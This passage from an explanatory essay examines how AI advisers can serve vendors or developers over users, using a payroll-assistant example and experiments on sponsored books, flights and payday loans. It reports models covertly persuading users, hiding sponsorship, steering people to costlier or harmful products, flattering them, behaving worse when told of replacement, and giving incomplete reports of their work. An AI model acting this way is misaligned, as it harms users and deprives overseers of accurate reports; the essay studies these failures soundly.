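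Cain is defending his own findings here, but his objection seems right, and Church and Kuang concede that punishment is less certain outside the laboratory. Disclosure seems to work best when clients can later find out that the advice was bad, which they mostly can't with credence goods. Competition may help in some markets, since Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

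It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to a machine. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to feel licensed to exaggerate by a notice on the screen, but strategic exaggeration doesn't require feelings. If sales fall after the notice appears, a company that tunes its assistant to restore them could end up with a pushier assistant, even if nobody intended to build one. Readers would also still have trouble ignoring a number, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

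### What takes the place of pay and reputation in a machine?

Unlike a payroll clerk, who works for a salary and cares what colleagues think of him, an AI model has no salary or career. Its advice still favors some options over others, and three separate things can cause this.

The first is the *training signal*, the measure of success that the developer uses to adjust the model. Often people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which are usually but not always correct, and flattery is one familiar result. LaCroix argues that no developer can specify a goal completely, so what training rewards will differ somewhat from what people want, even if everyone involved means well.

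The *developer's revenue* also influences advice indirectly, by affecting which behaviour the developer rewards and which versions of the model it keeps on sale. A developer that sells subscriptions gains when customers stay, one that charges by usage gains from longer answers, and one that takes commissions gains from sales. Search results are an older example of the same influence. Aryal and colleagues cite allegations that Apple reworked its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd.

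Finally, the *deployer's instructions* come from the business that builds a product on the model. The payroll vendor could add "when in doubt, block the claim" in a minute, without retraining the model, and the officer would normally never see the instruction.

The three can conflict. A model trained on people's approval may lean towards the officer's stated view that a claim is fine, while the vendor's instruction favours blocking it. The nurse who made the claim has no say in either case. LaCroix stresses that an AI system has many principals, including developers, companies, users and the people its decisions affect, and that it can serve one group very well at the expense of another. We therefore need to specify whom a system should be aligned with before we can judge whether it is aligned.

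Someone with enough access could measure the effect of the vendor's instructions by running the same claims through the same model with and without them. If the assistant blocks 80 claims in 1,000 with the instructions and 50 without, the instructions account for the extra 30. If it blocks 80 either way, the cause lies in the model or the claims. It would be much harder to tell whether a bias in the model came from careless ratings or a commercial decision, because both act through training.

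### Which remedies reach a machine?

Employers and clients have several ways to keep a human adviser honest. Most of these still work to some extent when the adviser is an AI system, but they act on a company rather than on the system itself.

| Remedy | Effect on a human adviser | Effect on the model | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Makes good results pay | None directly; the nearest thing is reward during training | Works if the fee depends on correct decisions |
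| Dismissal | Threatens income and reputation | Ends its use | Costs the company a sale |
| Lawsuit | Threatens money and reputation | None | Works if the client can prove harm and the contract allows a claim |
| Licence | Sets an entry test, and a regulator can withdraw it | A test could keep out a bad version, but says little about the next one | Works where the product needs a licence to be sold |

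The officer can't offer the model a bonus, because it has no use for money. Training has a similar effect and is better in one respect, since a change reaches every copy of the model at once. But only the developer, or a vendor that trains the model further, can do this. The officer could create an incentive like the gold bonus through a contract that ties the vendor's fee to correct decisions. The contract would have to count wrongly approved claims as well as wrongly blocked ones, and she would need to audit a sample of claims to find the overpayments.

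Dismissal influences a clerk mainly as a threat, because he handles each claim knowing he could be fired. There is little reason to think that threatening to switch vendors makes the assistant more careful. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several developers behaved worse when given information that they were about to be replaced. Those scenarios were artificial, and a payroll assistant would rarely be in one, but they don't support using dismissal as an incentive for the model. Losing one hospital may matter a lot to the vendor, but it is probably too small a loss for the developer of the vendor's model to notice.

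Lawsuits also have difficulty reaching a distant developer. The officer's employer has a contract with the vendor, but perhaps none with the developer, even if the fault lies in how the developer trained the model. The contract may also limit the vendor's liability. Licences protect patients partly because a doctor who loses one can't practise. But payroll clerks generally don't need a licence, and where payroll software doesn't need one either, there is no licence to take away from the model or the company.

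Even when a remedy reaches the company, it helps the officer only if the company responds by changing the training or the instructions. The company might rewrite its terms of service instead.

### Does a machine without self-interest remove the conflict?

There is a reasonable case that an AI assistant has no conflict of interest with the people it advises. It has no friends on the night ward to favour and no wish to go home early. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no values of its own, only objectives that people have programmed, so it has no inherent conflict with humans. Rauba and colleagues add that unequal information alone does no harm when agents report truthfully and their incentives are fully aligned. The ward manager's example supports them, because when her bias is zero she can report an exact figure and the officer can believe it.

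This shows less than it seems to, because a machine can remove the clerk's personal conflicts of interest but introduce the vendor's, which the officer can't detect by watching anyone's face. Rauba and colleagues themselves argue that some AI models already pursue goals nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement, and that economists' tools for managing self-interested people therefore apply to these models. Most of the evidence they cite comes from simulations, so it shows what such models can do more than what they ordinarily do.

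LaCroix also points out that an agent with exactly the same incentives as its principal can still act against her wishes if the two have different information. Suppose the officer tells the assistant to clear all the overtime claims by Friday, and it again uses the rota where clock records won't open, which blocks 30 valid claims. Nobody gained from this, and the assistant did what she asked. The officer knew that the rota was unreliable but didn't think to say so, and the assistant didn't mention the missing records in its short report.

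The two positions differ mainly over communication. If each side could tell the other everything relevant without effort, shared aims would be enough, as Rauba and colleagues say. In practice, nobody can write down every exception to an overtime agreement, and coding agents' reports covered only about a tenth of what the agents had done. Such gaps in communication would remain even if no vendor sought a profit.

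The officer therefore has to find out why the assistant blocks night claims. If it does so because the vendor earns money from blocked claims, she needs a different contract. If it does so because nobody told it that a shift can end the day after it starts, a new contract won't help, but adding a sentence to its instructions might.

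## Can people tell when an AI adviser serves someone else?

The payroll officer can't read the vendor's instructions to the assistant, so she has to judge from its answers whether it favours the vendor. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell whether an adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. Shopping experiments test more directly whether people can detect favouritism, because researchers can decide which products an AI system favours, then count how many people choose those products and how many notice the bias.

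### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

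| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

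Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the search page did not differ significantly from that. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference either. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it redirected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book:

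$$\frac{61.2 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 0.47$$

This assumes that persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book.

The researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias. Hiding its aim also made the chatbot less persuasive, because it praised and criticised less, but it was still much more persuasive than the neutral one.

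The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison is weaker than the others. They suggest people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. The detection score may also understate what people knew, since someone who has read "Sponsored" on a book may not think of it as hidden bias.

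Human advisers in Cain's experiments exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The chatbots' arguments were almost the same with or without labels, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The chatbots described sponsored books in 67 more words, on average, than other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the unsponsored ones or described them briefly and flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused people's choices. But someone who looks only for exaggerated praise could easily miss this kind of bias. The payroll officer could look for a similar imbalance, such as a full paragraph of reasons for blocking a claim and half a line on why it might be valid.

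### Did the steering cost anyone anything?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbots created real conviction. This seems too strong, because well over half of every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Most participants apparently didn't care much about their choice.

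The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but it didn't measure any loss to them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average about as good as the others, and participants spent none of their own money. A real sponsor might pay to promote something worse or more expensive, which would do buyers more harm.

Some people minded being steered. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups. It fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, a drop that could be due to chance.

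### What a model does with a gentle hint

Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their chatbots to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models each play a travel-booking assistant whose company earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

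Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned that flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops, so a user who checked those details would have found nothing wrong. The payroll assistant could likewise favour the vendor by leaving out a rule, even if every rule it quoted was genuine.

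The 65% is uncertain because another language model judged whether each reply had disclosed the sponsorship. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on other models and gave the same 1,000 replies to different judges. One judge found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 33%.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation to the recommendations:

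$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha - \beta\,\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{user's wealth}} + \gamma \times \text{commission}\right)$$

Here *σ* turns any number into a probability, *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, and *β* and *γ* are the weights it gives to the user's money and the company's. Most models responded to the user's money, but few responded consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it about 80 percentage points more likely to recommend the expensive flight.

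GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have followed the hint whenever the user could afford it, regardless of how much the company stood to gain. If the payroll assistant works similarly, the officer can't judge how biased it is from the size of the vendor's fee, and needs to know what the vendor has told it to do.

Even good instructions need testing, because they can have the opposite of the intended effect. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in most cases recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, frequently more than 90% of the time.

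### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do themselves. They added short requests to the user's message, one at a time, and counted how often models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
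| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request almost removed the effect in all 12 models. The table was probably only part of the reason, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and the sponsored one was never the cheapest. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. Few decisions have such a simple rule, so the method may be less helpful to someone choosing a pension or a surgeon.

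Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In one of the original tests, a user in financial trouble asked for advice. Wu and colleagues had told the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, but only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, but the nine other models did so at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the ten open models promoted them in 95.8% of replies, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200.

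The replication counted any reply that contained certain words, such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against such a loan. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put this overcount below 2%, but even if they had found no miscounts in those 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three. They argue that comparisons can't protect someone who needs money immediately. This is plausible, but they tested the table only on flights.

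The payroll officer could use the same idea by asking for a table of each employee's contracted hours, clock times and the rule that applies before she sees any decisions. If the assistant then blocked a claim that the table supported, she would see the contradiction.

A table helps only if it includes what matters, and an assistant's questions can influence what gets included. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with invented products and simulated shoppers. For example, one pair of headphones was more comfortable, the other was better in another respect, and their batteries were equally good. If the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper can't say that she cares most about the other pair's strength. One model asked the shopper a question, and a second model, which was given no information about sponsorship,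 made the recommendation. When the first model was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and avoid its rival's, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. Telling the first model only that the company would benefit had no effect.

Li tested only 40 similar cases, so the numbers mean little outside the experiment. But the same thing could happen in payroll if the assistant asked a nurse whether her shift was on the rota but not when she clocked out.

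### Higher prices for people who seem rich

An assistant can also work against its user without being paid to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of 32 invented people and asked for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", were identical for everyone, as were the 200 options and their prices. Nobody told the models to consider wealth.

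Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every category with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap overall. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more, and the insurance cost $284 a month more.

This may be reasonable advice, because a wealthy traveller may want a better seat, but it is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

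Stating a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as cheap for someone with that much money. Hiding financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding a person's job sometimes widened it, probably because the models then relied more on the financial details that remained.

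A single user can hardly detect this because she sees only her own recommendations. Researchers detected it by comparing the recommendations given to invented users who had made the same request. A real user could partly check for it by asking again with the assistant's access to her email and profile switched off.

### Telling people what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when the facts don't justify it. It needs no sponsor, since training on people's approval can produce it. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user, and raters prefer that one six times in ten. In the standard mathematical model of this kind of training, the odds that the system gives the agreeable answer become

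$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{k}$$

where *k* is how strongly training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If the two answers were equally likely at first and *k* is 5, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, so the model agrees with the user 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model, although no rater wanted a flatterer.

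The best-known case of AI sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a trial with some users had gone well, but a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

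The favourable trial is worrying because users' approval did not reveal a fault that training on approval had helped to cause. People noticed the flattery once the model was in wide use, but it was extreme and they could compare examples online. Milder flattery would be much harder to spot, especially for people who think they deserve it. Advisers that opened with flattery were also more persuasive in Jones and colleagues' experiments, though the flattery may not have been the reason.

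The payroll officer could mistake the assistant's sycophancy for good judgement. If she says she suspects a claim and the assistant agrees, she may feel it has confirmed her view. She can check whether it is just following her opinion by submitting the claim in two separate conversations, saying in one that it looks valid and in the other that it looks wrong. If the assistant agrees with her both times, she can't use its decision to judge the claim.

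### Which assistants carry advertising?

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test advertisements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Testing began in the United States in February, and by late October ads had reached 89 countries, as Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports.

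ChatGPT may show ads on Free and Go accounts but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The payroll officer might therefore see ads in a personal account on her phone but not in her employer's account. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI has published several rules:

- Ads appear below the answer, with a label.
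- Ads do not influence the answers.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations.
- Ads do not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s.

OpenAI says in its help pages, quoted by TechInformed, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses and that ads run on separate systems from the model. But the conversation does influence which ads appear. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a mattress ad beside advice on mattresses.

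If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its ads are very different from the chatbots that Salvi and colleagues instructed to persuade people, so the 61% figure can't be used to estimate the ads' effect. The nearest comparison is the neutral chatbot that showed sponsored books first, which barely changed people's choices. Reuters also reports that in September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses. These could be more like the persuasive chatbots if sponsors decide what the agents recommend.

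Maier and colleagues note that Google has shown ads to desktop users in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, since May 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

Sellers can influence an AI's answers even if the AI company refuses ads. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose between skincare products that were identical except for their brands. An invented brand beat a famous one only about 4% of the time. When its description cited invented clinical evidence, it won 73% of the time. A seller can do this without a deal with the AI company, and a label for paid ads wouldn't cover it.

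Outsiders can't easily confirm that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but people can trust biased advice. In the book experiment, participants were more satisfied with the chatbots, including the one that was secretly persuading them, than with the search page. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times from an account with ads and one without, and compare the brands it recommends. Both accounts would have to use the same model, since different models might recommend different brands even without ads.

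## When is an imperfectly aligned adviser good enough to rely on?

An adviser that sometimes favours someone else can still be worth using. Many people would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but they let the adviser choose their investments because the adviser knows more than they do. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this makes sense. They treat handing over a decision as itself a decision, and the right choice depends on the adviser's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values (how closely its aims match the user's) and its *reach* (the options and problems open to it). The payroll officer hands over her decisions whenever she signs the assistant's list without checking it.

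### Trusting an adviser with any decision

Suppose first that the assistant wants exactly what the officer wants. Should she let it make any decision at all, whatever that decision turns out to be? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is rational exactly when she *totally trusts* the adviser. This means that if she learns that the adviser's estimate of something is at least a certain number, her own estimate should then be at least that number too:

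$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{officer}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{adviser}}(X) \geq t\big] \geq t$$

Here *X* is any quantity, *t* is any number, and each 𝔼 is one party's estimate. For example, if she learns that the assistant estimates a ward's overtime at 40 hours or more, she should expect at least 40 hours too. *X* can also be the benefit of choosing one option over another, so a rule about estimates can settle who should decide.

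Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, which could stand for a valid and an invalid claim. The officer thinks the two are equally likely. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

| | If the claim is valid | If the claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's confidence that it is valid | 80% | 10% |
| Assistant's estimate of the gain from paying | 0.6 | −0.8 |
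| Assistant's estimate of the gain from blocking | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Assistant's decision | Pay | Block |
| Result for the officer | 1 | 1 |

She expects to earn 0 if she decides alone, whichever option she picks, and 1 if she lets the assistant decide. The assistant says "80%" only when the claim is valid, so when she hears that number she can be certain the claim is valid, rather than just 80% confident.

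Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an adviser that assigns only 20% probability to whichever possibility is true. It makes the wrong choice every time, so the person it advises would do better to decide alone.

Few advisers deserve total trust, because total trust covers every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

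### Why one disagreement is enough

The condition is much harder to meet when the adviser may have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the officer should be willing to let the assistant make every possible decision only if she would agree with its preferences between any two options once she knew what it believed and wanted. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment.

Suppose that the assistant may prefer its vendor's time clocks to a rival's slightly better ones, and that it agrees with the officer about everything else. The proof turns this one disagreement into a decision that she shouldn't hand over:

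1. Take the two options they would disagree about, here the two makes of clock.
2. Construct a decision in which the choice matters only if the assistant has this preference. Otherwise, both options have the same outcome.
3. Whenever the choice matters, the assistant picks the worse option, so she does better to decide for herself.

Even if the assistant is excellent at everything else, that can't make up for the officer's loss, because nothing else is at stake in this decision. The proof therefore depends on the word "every". If the officer only asks about overtime claims, she will never face the decision about clocks.

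Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much difference it makes to narrow the range of decisions. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes it is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the adviser says 60% and certainly stay dry if it says 40%. She should let the adviser decide whether to buy, whatever the price, because its choice is never worse on average than the one she would make alone. This is rational even though they will sometimes disagree. If the price is 90p and the adviser says 60%, for example, it will refuse a ticket that she would then want to buy.

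The theorem shows that relying on an imperfectly aligned adviser would leave her worse off on some possible decision, but it doesn't show that the loss would be large. It also doesn't rule out handing over a large bundle of decisions in which she expects the gains to exceed the losses, and Herrmann and colleagues explicitly allow this.

### A worked example of steering

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A right choice is worth 100 to the user and a wrong one is worth 0. She is right 70% of the time on her own, and a fully aligned adviser is right 75% of the time. A third adviser is right 90% of the time when it is trying to help, but in a share *s* of cases it steers her to an option that suits its vendor and is worth only 40 to her. On average, its advice is worth

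$$90(1 - s) + 40s = 90 - 50s$$

The third adviser beats the aligned one when *s* is below 30%, and it beats her own judgement when *s* is below 40%. Even if it steers her against her interests in one case in five, she gets 80 from it, compared with 75 from the aligned adviser.

The limit depends on how bad the steered option is. If it were worth 0 instead of 40, the third adviser would beat the aligned one only while *s* was below about 17%. LaCroix's question of whom a system should be aligned with also matters, because if the 100 and the 40 measure value to the hospital, they leave out the harm a blocked claim does to the nurse.

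Now suppose that one case in ten is worth ten times as much as the others. In these large cases, a right choice is worth 1,000 and a steered one 400. All the advisers are as accurate on large cases as on small ones, and the third adviser steers in 10% of cases overall.

| Who decides | Average value per case |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 133 |
| The aligned adviser | 142.5 |
| The third adviser, steering equally often in large and small cases | 161.5 |
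| The third adviser, steering in all the large cases and no others | 121 |
| The third adviser for small cases, the aligned adviser for large ones | 156 |

The rate of steering is the same in the third and fourth rows, and far below the 30% limit, but the third adviser goes from best in the third row to worst in the fourth. A vendor has reason to prefer the fourth row, since it probably has most to gain from the large cases. A user who checked a random sample would find nine in ten recommendations honest. If she can tell in advance which cases are large, she could protect herself by giving the third adviser only the small ones, as in the last row.

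An unnoticed change in the adviser can also reverse the answer. Suppose the cases are again of equal value and the third adviser steers 10% of the time, so its advice is worth 85. After three months, an update raises *s* to 60% and the value falls to 60. If the user never notices, she averages about 66 over the year, less than the 70 she would have got alone. If she notices one month after the update and switches to the aligned adviser, she averages about 76, slightly more than if she had used the aligned adviser all year. The third adviser is therefore the better choice only if she can detect the change fairly quickly.

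### Giving an adviser more or less reach

Access to more options can make an adviser useful even when its accuracy and values are the same as those of the person relying on it. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes. Bob has access to those three and two more that contain only gains. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.90. She would therefore gain by paying him any fee below 1.23 per box to act for her, even though their interests in the fee conflict.

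Giving an assistant more power can also increase the harm it does. If the payroll assistant can change employees' bank details as well as mark their claims, its worst mistake is much more expensive. The officer may therefore want to limit what the assistant can do, and economists have studied how strict such limits should be.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an AI system that knows the right action but prefers one that is too high by a fixed amount. The ward manager who wanted slightly more of the overtime budget than her ward needed had the same kind of bias, but she could only give advice. The officer could instead let her set the grant herself, with or without an upper limit. The table shows the officer's typical error as a share of the budget. It uses the paper's formula for the best limit, which is 1 minus the bias when the officer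 knows the bias.

| Manager's bias | Manager only advises | Manager decides freely | Manager decides up to the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When the bias is small, the officer does better to let the manager decide than to ask her for advice, because she uses everything she knows and takes only the extra 0.05. When the bias is 0.30, the officer would do slightly better to grant half the budget every time than to let the manager decide without a limit. But with a limit of 0.70, letting her decide becomes worthwhile again.

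Bergemann and colleagues also show what it costs not to know the bias. If the system can act freely, the average squared error is

$$\text{average loss} = (\text{mean bias})^2 + \text{variance of the bias}$$

A manager whose bias is certain to be 0.15 causes an average loss of 0.0225. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0 or 0.30, its mean is still 0.15 but the average loss doubles. Large errors cause disproportionately more loss, so uncertainty about the bias adds to the average loss. In the steering example, only the average *s* mattered because each steered case caused the same loss.

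An alternative is to limit how many cases the adviser can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a designer who knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. She asks an AI system how success relates to an attribute that 60% of patients have and 40% lack. In the best case, the treatment helps exactly the patients who lack the attribute, and an honest system would report this. A hostile system could instead report that the treatment helps two-thirds of the patients who have the attribute and none of the others. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report is consistent with everything the designer knows, and she treats only the patients who have the attribute, none of whom the treatment can help.

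Checking the advice against known averages therefore isn't enough, but she can control how many patients the system influences. If she knows that only 25% need treatment, and the attribute she reveals picks out 1% of patients, a hostile system can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. An honest one can't help many people either. In a revised version, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) find that a designer who accepts more risk should extend the system's role from cases with uncertain outcomes to more certain ones. On this reasoning, the payroll officer should start by giving the assistant the claims she finds hardest to judge. Where she already knows that nearly all claims are valid, the assistant can add little and could do more harm.

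### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Even a good adviser is useful only if the user knows when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways users can get this wrong. They can follow the AI too often or too rarely, which causes *reliance loss*, or follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases, which causes *discrimination loss*.

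To measure them, the researchers look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Suppose the officer and the assistant disagree about 100 claims, half for weekday shifts and half for night shifts, and either the officer or the assistant is right about each claim. The assistant is right about 90% of the weekday claims and 30% of the night claims. If the officer always follows it, she gets 60 claims right. If she follows it on weekday claims and her own judgment on night claims, she gets 80 right, which is the most she can get if she has only the type of shift to help her choose between the two answers. The table compares three less successful patterns.

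| Weekday claims where she follows it | Night claims where she follows it | Claims right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 54 | 8 | 18 |

In the first row, she follows the assistant on 50 claims out of 100, exactly as often as she should, but does worst of all. In the other two rows, she follows it on 70. The best score she could get at that rate is 72, so following it too often loses her eight claims. Any further shortfall comes from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain available from choosing well when to follow it, which here is 80 − 60 = 20 claims.

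Over-reliance then means following the assistant more often than the best rule would, whereas the usual definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice. The officer can accept a wrong recommendation without over-relying, because following the assistant may have been the best bet given what she knew.

Guo and colleagues used the measure to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In the one by Bansal and colleagues, people answering logic questions followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore hardly have helped, but an explanation that showed when the AI was likely to fail might have.

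In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering people's opinions. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's relied on the AI at closer to the right rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Answering first may therefore make the payroll officer more independent without helping her spot the assistant's mistakes.

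The measure probably exaggerates discrimination loss. When every case is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about similar cases, so the main analysis in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers. Some of the loss it finds may therefore be unavoidable, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a stricter method that groups similar cases. The measure also requires the person's own answer to each question, which the officer often doesn't have.

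### Can the officer use any of this?

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have coherent beliefs and preferences and choose whatever they expect to be best. They admit that neural networks often don't fit this description, since the networks' preferences can be inconsistent and change with context. They defend the assumption by arguing that if alignment is hard to establish for a transparent, rational adviser, it will be harder for an opaque one.

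That is a good defence of the theorem about handing over every decision. The steering example, which covers only one kind of decision, needs less defence because it doesn't depend on the adviser believing or wanting anything. It depends only on how often the adviser is right, how often it steers and what the steered options are worth.

How coherent AI systems are is still an open question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) calls it "largely an empirical matter" whether they have beliefs and other stable mental states. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT models often passed standard tests of consistent choice, and in which larger models' preferences were more consistent with one another. They add that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. An estimate of the payroll assistant's values therefore applies to the model together with the vendor's instructions, and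 may no longer hold if either changes.

A bigger difficulty is that the user has to estimate quantities that are hard to observe. Suppose the officer reviews a sample of recommendations and concludes that the assistant steered her in 10% of them, which is well below both limits in the worked example. But most shoppers in the book experiment never noticed that a chatbot was persuading them. If the officer recognises only one steered case in four, the true rate is 40%, and she would do just as well without the adviser.

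Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user could learn by trial, sometimes deciding for herself and sometimes letting the adviser decide, then increasingly choosing whichever gives better results. In simple simulations, this method usually settled on the right choice when the results didn't vary much. The user has to see how each decision turned out, but the officer often doesn't when someone is overpaid. Herrmann and colleagues also say the method becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The officer could try the assistant on small claims for a few months, but repeated mistakes would do too much harm for an employer to choose a pension scheme this way.

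## What can a human in the loop check, and what needs someone else?

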